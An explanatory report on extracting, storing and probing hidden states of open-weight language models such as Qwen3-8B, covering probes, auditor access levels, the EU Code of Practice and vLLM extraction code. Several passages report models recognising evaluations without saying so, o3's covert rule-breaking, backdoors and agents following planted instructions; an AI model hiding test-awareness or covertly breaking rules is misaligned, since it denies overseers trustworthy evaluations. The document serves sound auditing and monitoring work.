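# Reading the hidden states of open-weight language models: access, extraction, storage, reuse and limits

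## Hidden states, logits and text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. For each piece of text, every stage of the computation produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state* or *activation*. Chatbot users see only the final text. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters, or *weights*, anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own hardware can also record its hidden states.

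An evaluator who wants to know whether a model lies, or has some other trait its developer would not want, can ask it questions many times, in many wordings, and study the answers. This is an *output-level test*, which uses only what the model emits. Such tests need few resources and also work on closed models, so an evaluator needs a reason to read hidden states as well. What an evaluator can learn from hidden states but not from repeated questioning depends on where these vectors come from and how the model turns them into text.

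### From token to output

Before a model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

The running example is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team with about eight billion parameters. The model first looks up each token number in a table and retrieves a row of 4,096 numbers, the token's *embedding*. At this point the vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence.

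The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds that update to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + update(l)

Here h(0) is the embedding and h(36) is the vector after the last layer. The running vector h(l) is called the *residual stream*. Each layer only adds to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of 36 updates. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines a layer's contribution as the difference h(l+1) − h(l).

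The update has two parts, one from *attention*, which combines information from the vectors at the current and all earlier positions, and one from a *feed-forward network*, which works on each position separately. Attention makes the vector for "bat" depend on the words before it. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector starts with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. In Qwen3-8B, both parts work from a normalised copy of the stream (one rescaled to a standard size), while the stream itself keeps its scale.

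*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. This is the main reason to record hidden states there rather than inside a layer. For example, the values of h(20) for every token so far contain everything that later layers will use.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a large matrix, the *unembedding*, with one row for each possible next token. The configuration file for Qwen3-8B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gives this matrix 151,936 rows, slightly more than the tokenizer's 151,669 entries. Writing g for the normalised vector and U for the matrix, the result is

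z = Ug

with a constant added in some models. The 151,936 numbers in z are the *logits*, one score per candidate token. A function named *softmax* turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The software then draws one token at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities. For Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page recommends a *temperature* of 0.6, which means dividing all logits by 0.6 before the softmax. In the three-token example, this raises the most likely token's probability from 0.67 to 0.82. The recommended settings also limit the draw to the 20 highest-scoring tokens, and then to the smallest group of these that holds 95% of the probability. The software adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process for the next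 one.

### What determines a hidden state

A hidden state depends only on the weights and the text up to and including its own token. The text means everything in the model's context, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. The model randomly samples the next token only after computing the hidden states for that step. So two people who feed the same text to the same *checkpoint* (one exact saved version of the weights) should get the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences.

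Ordinary software keeps some quantities derived from the vectors, which attention needs for later tokens, and discards the vectors themselves because it has no further use for them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for the Qwen3 models lists the option to return hidden states as off by default. Little is lost if the full text and the checkpoint survive, because running the checkpoint on the same text produces the vectors again.

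A prompt can also be recovered from its hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions and when training starts from randomly drawn weights, two different prompts have zero probability of giving the same final hidden state at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Their recovery algorithm uses the model's left-to-right structure to find the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first recorded vector, fixes that token, and moves to the second.

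Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower method on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from the last-layer vectors alone. When they compared the two methods on 100 prompts, the earlier algorithm recovered all of them. Although the prompts were short and the model was small, a file of hidden states deserves the same confidentiality as the text behind it.

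The theorem concerns exact real numbers, though, and stored vectors have finite precision. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary allows more possible texts than that once they are longer than about 3,800 tokens, and the model's configuration allows 40,960 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore produce identical stored vectors, although collisions among prompts people actually write may be as rare as the experiments suggest.

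If the text and the weights determine the hidden state, the hidden state contains no information about the input that someone with both could not work out. It may still be useful because it can hold the result of a computation in a form that is easy to read. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, for example, but someone who has the number still has to compute them. Similarly, the text of a deliberately false answer might look just like the text of an honest mistake, while a simple calculation on some intermediate vector could tell them apart. Whether such vectors exist for the traits evaluators care about is an empirical question.

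### How much a vector could hold

Hidden states look attractive because they are so much larger than tokens. Qwen3-8B produces one hidden state for every token at every layer, and each consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits. A token drawn from a vocabulary of about 152,000 carries at most log2(152,000) bits, or about 17. By this count, each hidden state has room for about 3,800 times as much information as the token the model emits.

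Both figures are upper bounds on how much information could fit in a hidden state. They are not evidence that it contains 65,536 bits of useful information, let alone 65,536 bits about honesty.

Text also usually carries far less information than its maximum, which for Qwen3-8B is 17 bits per token and would require all 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary to be equally likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token distribution at over a million positions in its answers to competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of tokens, so the preceding text had almost determined the next token. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, which is just under one bit if the entropy was computed with natural logarithms. Mathematical reasoning is fairly predictable, and other material would have higher entropy.

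Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of a vector's nominal capacity a model can use. They froze a model, placed one extra vector in front of its input, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text with at least 99% of tokens correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model whose vectors are as wide as Qwen3-8B's, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens and random word sequences of up to 792. The model could have guessed part of the book text without the vector. After subtracting that part, they measured about 4,900 bits supplied by the vector, roughly 7% of its nominal capacity.

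Width alone did not predict the result. Pythia-1.4B and the newer Llama-3.2-1B have the same theoretical capacity, but the first reproduced 160 tokens of book text and the second 512. Kuratov and colleagues also optimised a separate vector for each text. The hidden states of an ordinary run are not optimised in this way, and the experiment does not measure what they contain.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) calculate in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that a full set of logits for one position of Qwen3-8B takes 303,872 bytes, while the final hidden state takes 8,192. The logits add no information to the hidden state, because the model computes them all from its 4,096 numbers by z = Ug, where g is the final hidden state and U is the output matrix. For someone who has U, each logit gives one linear equation in 4,096 unknowns. If the model reports probabilities instead, solving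 for g takes 4,097 of them, because adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on real models, and for Qwen3-8B the reconstruction error dropped below their threshold of one millionth at exactly 4,097 tokens.

An evaluator with the weights and the complete logits can recover the final normalised hidden state. The argument that different prompts produce different hidden states may also extend to outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different output distributions. Many commercial services expose only the top 20 logits, however, so *What do your logits know?* (2026) ranks the hidden state as the richest record of the input, followed by partial logits and then the generated answer.

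Sampling answers to the same question repeatedly gives an estimate of the next-token probabilities that gets better for likely tokens but is poor for rare ones. Full logits give those probabilities without repeated sampling. Neither directly provides the residual stream at an intermediate layer, such as layer 12 or 20, before later layers convert it into next-token logits. If a model computes something there that later layers do not turn into a visible difference in the output, reading the hidden states might reveal it when questioning the model may not.

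### Probes, readings and their errors

A person can't interpret a vector of 4,096 numbers by looking at it. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether a statement is a lie. The probe's score for a new hidden state is called a *reading*.

The simplest probe is a single direction in the space of hidden states, given by a list d with as many numbers as the hidden state and scaled to length one. The reading is the projection of the hidden state onto d, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, with two numbers instead of 4,096, a hidden state of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The probe flags the statement if the reading is above a chosen threshold.

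It is somewhat surprising that such a crude calculation ever works on a deep nonlinear network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture makes this likely. The unembedding and the part of attention that copies content between positions are both linear maps, so any property the model passes on through them must be available to a linear calculation.

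In one test, a two-layer transformer was trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs, the numbers formed a regular circular pattern and the linear probe also succeeded. This toy model is very different from Qwen3-8B, but it shows that a linear probe can fail to recover information that the model uses.

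The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe separates two classes. For a probe meant to score lies higher than honest statements, it is the share of lie-honest pairs in which the lie scores higher. Suppose the probe gives three lies scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.6, and four honest statements scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 1.0, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A probe that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

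AUROC measures how well the scores are ordered and does not depend on a threshold. Acting on a reading requires a threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest statements that the threshold wrongly flags. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches all three lies but also flags one in four honest statements, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 1.2 lowers the rate to zero but misses one lie, while the AUROC stays at 0.92.

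Seven statements are too few to estimate either figure, and the number of answers screened matters at least as much as the rate. An evaluator who screens 10,000 honest answers with a false positive rate of 1% should expect about 100 false alarms. If the batch also contains ten lies and the probe catches them all, ten of the roughly 110 flagged answers are lies.

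## What access is required and who has it

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights and can run them can record its hidden states. A closed model runs only on machines its developer controls, so the developer decides which outsiders may see its hidden states, and at the start of 2026 very few could.

### Levels of access

Auditors take their terms for access from software testing. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send a system any input and study the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes *grey-box* access as limited access to the system's inner workings, such as input embeddings, neuron activations or next-token probabilities. *White-box* access is full access, including weights, activations, *gradients* (measures of how the output would shift if a given weight or input changed slightly) and the ability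 to *fine-tune* the model (train it further).

A probe needs only the vectors the model computes while processing text, so limited access to activations is enough. The evaluator doesn't need the model's gradients and doesn't change its weights.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also classify observing inner activations as grey-box access. They reserve white-box access for evaluators who can change the activations as well as view them, or who can obtain gradients. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box.

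An evaluator whose access an audit report labels "grey-box" may not have seen any hidden states. In their table of techniques, Casper and colleagues use next-token probabilities as the standard example of grey-box access and mark the study of a model's internal mechanisms as impossible at that level. Such study becomes possible with what they call *de facto white-box* access, where the evaluator can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. A reader of an audit therefore needs to know which layers and token positions the evaluator could record, and from which checkpoint.

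### What the evaluator of an open-weight model needs

An evaluator needs the weights of the exact model version under study. Developers often publish several checkpoints under similar names, such as a *base* model trained only to continue text and a version trained further to hold conversations, and they sometimes replace files after release. Hugging Face gives every revision of a model's files its own identifier, which an evaluator can record to fetch the same files later.

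Weights are only tables of numbers, so the evaluator also needs the model code, which specifies the order of the calculations. General-purpose libraries include this code for common designs. Some new models come with their own code, which the evaluator must run but should inspect first, because it could do anything on their machine.

The tokenizer has to match the checkpoint, since otherwise the same text becomes different token numbers. Conversational models also need their *chat template*, which wraps each message in special tokens marking where it begins and who wrote it. For Qwen3-8B, the template also controls whether the model reasons at length before it answers. A bare question without the template is unlike the conversations the model learned from. The missing markers also change every later vector, because a hidden state depends on everything before it.

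The licence must allow the intended use. Qwen3-8B has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Meta doesn't license Llama 4 to individuals or companies based in the European Union.

Finally, the weights have to fit in memory, usually that of one or more graphics cards. The calculation is

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A 16-bit number takes two bytes and a 4-bit number half a byte. With a gigabyte (GB) as one billion bytes, this gives:

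| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fits on a consumer card with 24 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model needs two data-centre cards of 80 GB each. For the trillion-parameter model, the weights alone would take 25 such cards at 16 bits, or seven at 4 bits. Many of the largest open models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different ones.

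The sum is a minimum because the software also keeps the quantities that attention needs for later tokens during a run. For Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, these take about 147,000 bytes per token, or 6 GB for the full context of 40,960 tokens. The 24 GB card would then be nearly full before it held any recorded hidden states.

Storing weights at 4 bits also reduces accuracy. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds the weights and keeps a shared scaling factor for each small group of them. One 16-bit factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so the 8-billion-parameter model takes 4.5 GB instead of 4. The rounded model is also a different checkpoint. Its hidden states differ somewhat from the original's at every layer, even though its answers may look much the same, so an evaluator who trained a probe on one version has to check it again on the other.

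### Hosted copies and remote services

An evaluator without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. Most of these companies return only text and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so the model is in practice a black box, or close to one, to their customers.

The hosted copy may also differ from the download. To save money, the host may round the weights to fewer bits or shorten the context the model can use. It may apply a different version of the chat template, add its own instructions, filter the output or change the default sampling settings. It can also update any of these without telling customers.

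An evaluator can look for differences between the hosted copy and the download by sending both the same prompts and comparing their next-token probabilities. A large discrepancy shows that the two setups differ somewhere. Agreement on a few hundred prompts is weaker evidence that they match, because they could still diverge on long conversations or unusual inputs.

Someone who notices suspicious behaviour on a hosted copy of a model can feed the saved conversation into a downloaded copy and record the hidden states. These match the hidden states behind the original answer only if both copies used the same weights, instructions and template.

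A few remote services return hidden states. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University in the United States, hosts large open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which vectors to record or change, and the service runs it on the shared model and returns the results. This is close to the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, since the researcher can study the model's internals without holding the weights. However, the researcher can use only the models on offer and has to trust the operator about which checkpoint is running. The operator also handles the prompts and hidden states, which is a problem if the test questions are confidential.

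### What outsiders can see of closed models

The same kind of interface could give outsiders the hidden states of closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and that grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". A few collaborations with government institutes had tested deeper access, but the paper's examples are internal documents and *chains of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, rather than hidden states. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Their survey relies on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

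Developers use hidden states in their own tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May by the evaluation company Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Using the model's internals, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it in 6.5% of cases. The model said so in its reasoning in another 0.8%. An outsider with only the reasoning text could have found only the 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore asks for parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

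Developers have reasons to restrict access, since even next-token scores (logits) can reveal a model's width, the number of entries in its hidden state. Because z = Ug, the logits for all possible prompts lie in a space with at most that many dimensions. Someone who collects enough full sets of logits can measure the dimension of this space and so learn the width. Anyone who can see a hidden state can find the width by counting its entries. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to both activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model or, in the extreme case, its weights.

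They consider these risks manageable if the parameters stay on the developer's servers or the evaluator works on the developer's premises. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, addresses the same problem with a matrix relating types of access to risks. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them could train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that the arrangement has to protect both sides.

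Public promises of access often don't specify whether they cover hidden states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to ensure that independent evaluators have "sufficient access to frontier models", which could mean anything from a generous query limit to full activations. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, but the terms of each engagement would still have to give evaluators the right to record activations.

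### The EU Code's wording

The most specific official text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by enabling major cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

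Companies that sign the Code promise their evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators. A signatory must appoint such evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or an early search finds nobody qualified.

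The Code's requirement then depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. The glossary allows three ways to meet that standard. *Best practice* is what providers accept as the best available method. The *state of the art* is the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Signatories may also use more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art.

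Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to one of these standards. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access it adds | Matching standard | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints from training, versions without safety training, raw chains of thought, safety filters switched on or off | Best practice | No |
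| AL2 | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | State of the art | Not listed |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to the safety filters | More innovative | Yes |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. The levels also specify how much information evaluators get about the model and how long they have to study it. An AL3 evaluator, for instance, would see full internal test reports and have more than 20 business days.

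The AL2 access level does not include activations, although Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box and elsewhere count observing activations as grey-box access. They probably left activations out because they based AL2 largely on what companies had already given outsiders, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities. An evaluator who negotiates for AL2 and plans to use probes would have to ask for activations separately.

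Apollo Research wants guidelines under the AI Act to count intermediate activations as part of the state of the art. The glossary partly supports this reading because it refers to the forefront of research as well as to governance, and researchers already read activations on open models. If the standard depended only on what companies had agreed to before, they could keep activations out of it by refusing access to them. But because access must be "suitable and necessary", an evaluator must still show why outputs alone would not be enough to assess the risk in question.

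The Code's terms also matter for open-weight developers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents them alongside models from eight companies, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are public. Once a model's weights are published, everyone has white-box access. Before release, while the developer can still withhold the model, outsiders need the developer's permission to look for problems, just as they do with a closed model.

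### How much access an audit needs

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access to the trained model. They compare this with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's design without its weights, none of which determines how the finished model behaves, because the same data or design can produce many different models. The model's outputs, by contrast, are direct evidence about the model under audit.

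Black-box access also exposes little proprietary information, and auditors can use it before release and to test situations that have not yet occurred. The same test works on systems with different designs. Questioning a model repeatedly is far cheaper than questioning a company's hiring staff, who could also misreport how they would normally decide. A probe has few of these advantages because its user must fit it to each new checkpoint.

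Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide when an auditor needs more access. The auditor starts by presuming either that the model complies with a given limit or that it doesn't, and rejects that presumption only if the evidence is strong enough. Presuming compliance puts the burden of proof on the auditor, so the developer has a reason to provide more evidence only when the auditor presumes non-compliance.

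Suppose the rule is that fewer than one in 1,000 answers to a defined set of questions may contain a false statement, and the auditor presumes the model breaks it. The auditor draws 3,000 questions at random and finds no false statements in the answers. If the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can reject the presumption at the usual 5% level without looking inside the model.

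If the rule forbids only deliberate falsehoods, the auditor must distinguish a lying model from a mistaken one. If the two give identical answers in every test, any procedure based on those answers will flag both equally often, however many questions the auditor asks, so its rate of correct detections will equal its false positive rate. Better questions might separate the two models. If they don't, the auditor needs another kind of evidence, which hidden states might provide.

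Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests also fall short in more ordinary cases. No one can try every possible input to a language model, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of. Such tests have been unreliable at finding *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The evaluator also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter around it. A developer who knows the test could correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

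Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues don't propose to do without it, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Their main factual disagreement is over how well a good test result predicts behaviour in later use. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test. Apollo Research reports that covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when experimenters removed the model's reasoning about being in a test.

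That result supports more than black-box access, but not specifically access to hidden states, because the experimenters edited the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research also claims that developers would find it harder to train a warning sign out of the activations than out of the text, but gives no measurement for this. The case for deeper access also comes from an overlapping group of people. Stephen Casper is also an author of both 2026 papers on access. Apollo Research staff helped write two of the three papers, and Apollo would itself receive the access it recommends. The three papers and the post should therefore not count as four independent assessments, although none of this makes their argument wrong.

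An evaluator can sample outputs to directly check a claim about how often a model produces a certain output. Hidden states are worth requesting when the claim is about which internal process produced a text, different processes could have produced the same text, and there is evidence that reading the hidden states can tell those processes apart.

### Why findings on open models don't carry over to closed ones

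Most public evidence about reading hidden states comes from open-weight models, but as of October 2026 the most capable models are closed. Charnock and colleagues also argue for white-box methods using results from open models. An obvious shortcut would be to develop a probe on an open model and apply it to a closed one.

A probe trained on an open model can't be reused on a closed one. A direction found in Qwen3-8B fits only hidden states with 4,096 entries, and the closed model's hidden states may have a different width. Even if the widths match, the 200th entry in one model's vector has no fixed relation to the 200th in the other's, because each model develops its own internal arrangement during training. The evaluator would have to train a new probe on the closed model's hidden states, which they can't access.

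Conclusions about an open model's behaviour can't safely be applied to a closed model either. The two can differ in training data, safety training and the instructions they receive in use, and any of these differences could produce or remove a trait. Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at recognising tests and at hiding that they have done so. If that is right, an evaluator who finds no sign of concealment in an 8-billion-parameter model has learned little about a much stronger one. A flaw in an open model might also come from a training method that the closed model's developer never used.

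A procedure for building probes can carry over from open models to closed ones. Anyone can use an open model to check whether the resulting probes find a known trait, how many false alarms they raise and whether they fail when the wording changes. A closed model's developer, or an outsider with access to its activations, can repeat those steps on that model and measure the error rates again.

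## Extracting hidden states from a running model

To record hidden states, the evaluator loads the checkpoint, formats the text with the chat template, runs the model, captures the vectors, saves them with the token ids, and verifies that they are the intended ones. Most mistakes raise no error message, because a vector from the wrong layer or token has the same length as the right one (4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B).

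### Loading, formatting and saving

With Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, the first two steps look roughly like this:

```
tokenizer = load_tokenizer("Qwen/Qwen3-8B", revision)
model = load_model("Qwen/Qwen3-8B", revision, format = bfloat16)
ids = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(messages,
                                    add_generation_prompt = True)
```

Here `revision` identifies the exact files. The last argument adds the marker that opens the model's turn, so the prompt ends where the model is about to answer. Evaluators often read the hidden state there. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) takes it from a token just after the assistant marker, whose position differs between models because their templates differ.

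The number format also affects whether the extracted states are usable. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 has a far larger range and less precision. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in float16, and its hidden states exceeded the limit. Every vector at the three deeper layers Khatri recorded consisted of "not a number" entries. The third layer's output vectors were still finite, so checking only an early layer would have missed the problem.

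A saved vector is useless unless you know which token it belongs to. Khatri did not log the ids of generated tokens and had to reconstruct them from stored logits, which worked only because the model always chose the highest-scoring token rather than sampling at random. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) stores the vectors with the model's identity, the prompt, its length, the number of shortened inputs and the rule for choosing or averaging tokens. An evaluator should also record the model revision, the number format and the software versions.

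### Three ways to capture the vectors

The simplest route is to ask Transformers for everything:

```
out = model(ids, output_hidden_states = True)
h20 = out.hidden_states[20]        # one vector per token
save(ids, h20)
```

Hugging Face defines the returned hidden states as the embeddings plus the output of each layer, which makes 37 entries for Qwen3-8B. The library holds all 37 in memory even if the evaluator wants only one.

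The second route is a *hook*, a function that PyTorch, the software underneath Transformers, calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its work:

```
captured = []
def keep(layer, inputs, output):
    captured.append(output)

handle = model.model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(keep)
model(ids)
handle.remove()
save(ids, captured[0])
```

The list of layers starts at zero, so `layers[19]` is the twentieth layer and its output is h(20). Only that layer's vectors take up extra memory. The function must not return anything, because PyTorch would replace the layer's output with the returned value. Some versions of Transformers wrap the vectors in a tuple, in which case the evaluator has to take the first element.

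A hook can also go on a smaller part of the model, such as the attention or feed-forward network inside a layer, but it then captures only that part's contribution to the residual stream, not the stream itself. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) therefore specifies the output of the complete layer. In that project, saving hidden states during generation slowed the models substantially, and generation and extraction together took several weeks to months.

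The third route uses a *serving engine*, software built to run a model quickly for many requests at once. vLLM is a widely used open-source one. Its extraction feature needs settings for the layers and for the destination of the files:

```
engine = start_vllm("Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
    speculative_method = "extract_hidden_states",
    layer_ids = [20, 36],
    connector = "ExampleHiddenStatesConnector",
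    folder = "/tmp/hidden_states",
    chunked_prefill = off)

reply = engine.generate(ids, max_tokens = 1)
file = load(reply.hidden_states_path)
# file.token_ids:      one id per token
# file.hidden_states:  tokens x 2 layers x 4,096 numbers
```

For a few hundred prompts on an 8-billion-parameter model, the first two routes are easier to set up and check. The engine is worth the extra work when there are many long transcripts or the model must be split across several graphics cards.

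### How vLLM's extraction works

The names of these settings come from *speculative decoding*, a method for speeding up generation. A small *draft model* proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Some draft models, such as Eagle-3 models, propose better tokens when they receive hidden states from several layers of the large model. vLLM therefore already had code for passing hidden states from one model to another.

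Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how the developers reused that code in version 0.18.0:

1. vLLM sets up a dummy draft model next to the real one.
2. While the real model processes the prompt, vLLM sends the states of the chosen layers to the dummy.
3. The dummy has one imitation attention layer with its own cache, the memory in which attention normally keeps its quantities for earlier tokens. It does no attention and simply writes the hidden states into this cache.
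4. A *connector*, a component vLLM already used for moving cache contents elsewhere, copies the states to a file. The reply contains the file's path, since the vectors are too large to send back in the reply itself.

The design works because hidden states, like cache entries, come one per token, and each is valid only after the exact text that precedes it. vLLM can therefore manage memory for the hidden states with its existing cache code. But the dummy's cache takes up graphics card memory that the engine could otherwise use for more requests.

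Schmitt-Ulms lists *chunked prefill*, which processes a long prompt in several pieces, among the features this design makes possible. But according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page, chunked prefill is incompatible with extraction and users must turn it off. Following the documentation is safer, since an evaluator who turns chunked prefill off loses only some speed.

At release, the system saved hidden states only for prompt tokens. The current documentation lists a setting, `include_output_tokens`, that also saves the states of generated tokens. The setting is off by default and does not appear in vLLM's documentation for version 0.22.0, so it probably isn't available in that version or earlier ones. If a file has only as many vectors as the prompt has tokens, however long the answer was, the setting was off.

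In *v0.29.0*, the developers made a new execution system the default for all models, and they list hidden-state extraction among the functions they added to it.

### Replaying generated text

An evaluator with an older version, or with saved transcripts from somewhere else, can feed the finished transcript back to the model as a prompt:

```
answer_ids = engine.generate(prompt_ids, max_tokens = 2000)
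full_ids = prompt_ids + answer_ids
reply = engine.generate(full_ids, max_tokens = 1)
states = load(reply.hidden_states_path)
answer_states = states[length(prompt_ids) : ]
```

Later text can't change an earlier token's vector, so one pass over the whole transcript gives the same vectors as generation did, apart from rounding. This procedure is often called *teacher forcing*, because the model receives the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones. The client in Speculators, a companion library for training draft models, does this by sending saved token ids to vLLM and requesting a single new token.

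*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) combines two of the routes. It uses vLLM to generate reasoning text, then hooks to capture the hidden states in a full pass over each transcript. This makes it possible to read positions marked after generation, such as just before the reasoning begins and at several points during it.

The replay should use the saved token ids, because converting text back into tokens doesn't always restore the original sequence. A model can generate "unhappiness" as different tokens from the ones the tokenizer would choose, and re-tokenizing the text would then change every later vector. The chat template can cause larger differences. Qwen3's template removes the reasoning from earlier answers when it formats a multi-turn conversation, so an evaluator who rebuilds the transcript from its messages may replay it without the reasoning they meant to study.

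The hidden state at a token is computed with that token as input, but the model chose the token using the state one position earlier. To study how a model arrived at "yes", an evaluator therefore needs the vector at the position just before "yes". The replay also produces a vector for the last token of the answer, which the original run may lack because the model stopped without processing that token.

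### Plug-ins for vLLM

vLLM-Hook is a plug-in from IBM that can change a model's internal values as well as record them. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, write that vLLM doesn't support access to hidden states, which overlooks the built-in feature. For someone who only wants to record vectors, the choice between the two depends on speed, memory and convenience.

In vLLM-Hook, a configuration file specifies the model, layers and token positions. A *worker* inside the engine captures the vectors, and an optional *analyzer* processes them. One supplied example is a probe that reads the vector at the last prompt token before an AI agent's next step and estimates the probability that the agent is about to follow an instruction planted in its data. The probe can then flag the step before the agent takes it. Saving the vectors to disk is better suited to later analysis.

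Ordinary PyTorch hooks work in vLLM only in *eager* mode, which sends operations to the graphics card one at a time. By default, vLLM records the sequence of operations once and replays it, which is faster but bypasses the hooks. Version 1 of vLLM-Hook adds hidden-state capture to the recorded sequence, and Ko and colleagues describe the added delay as small.

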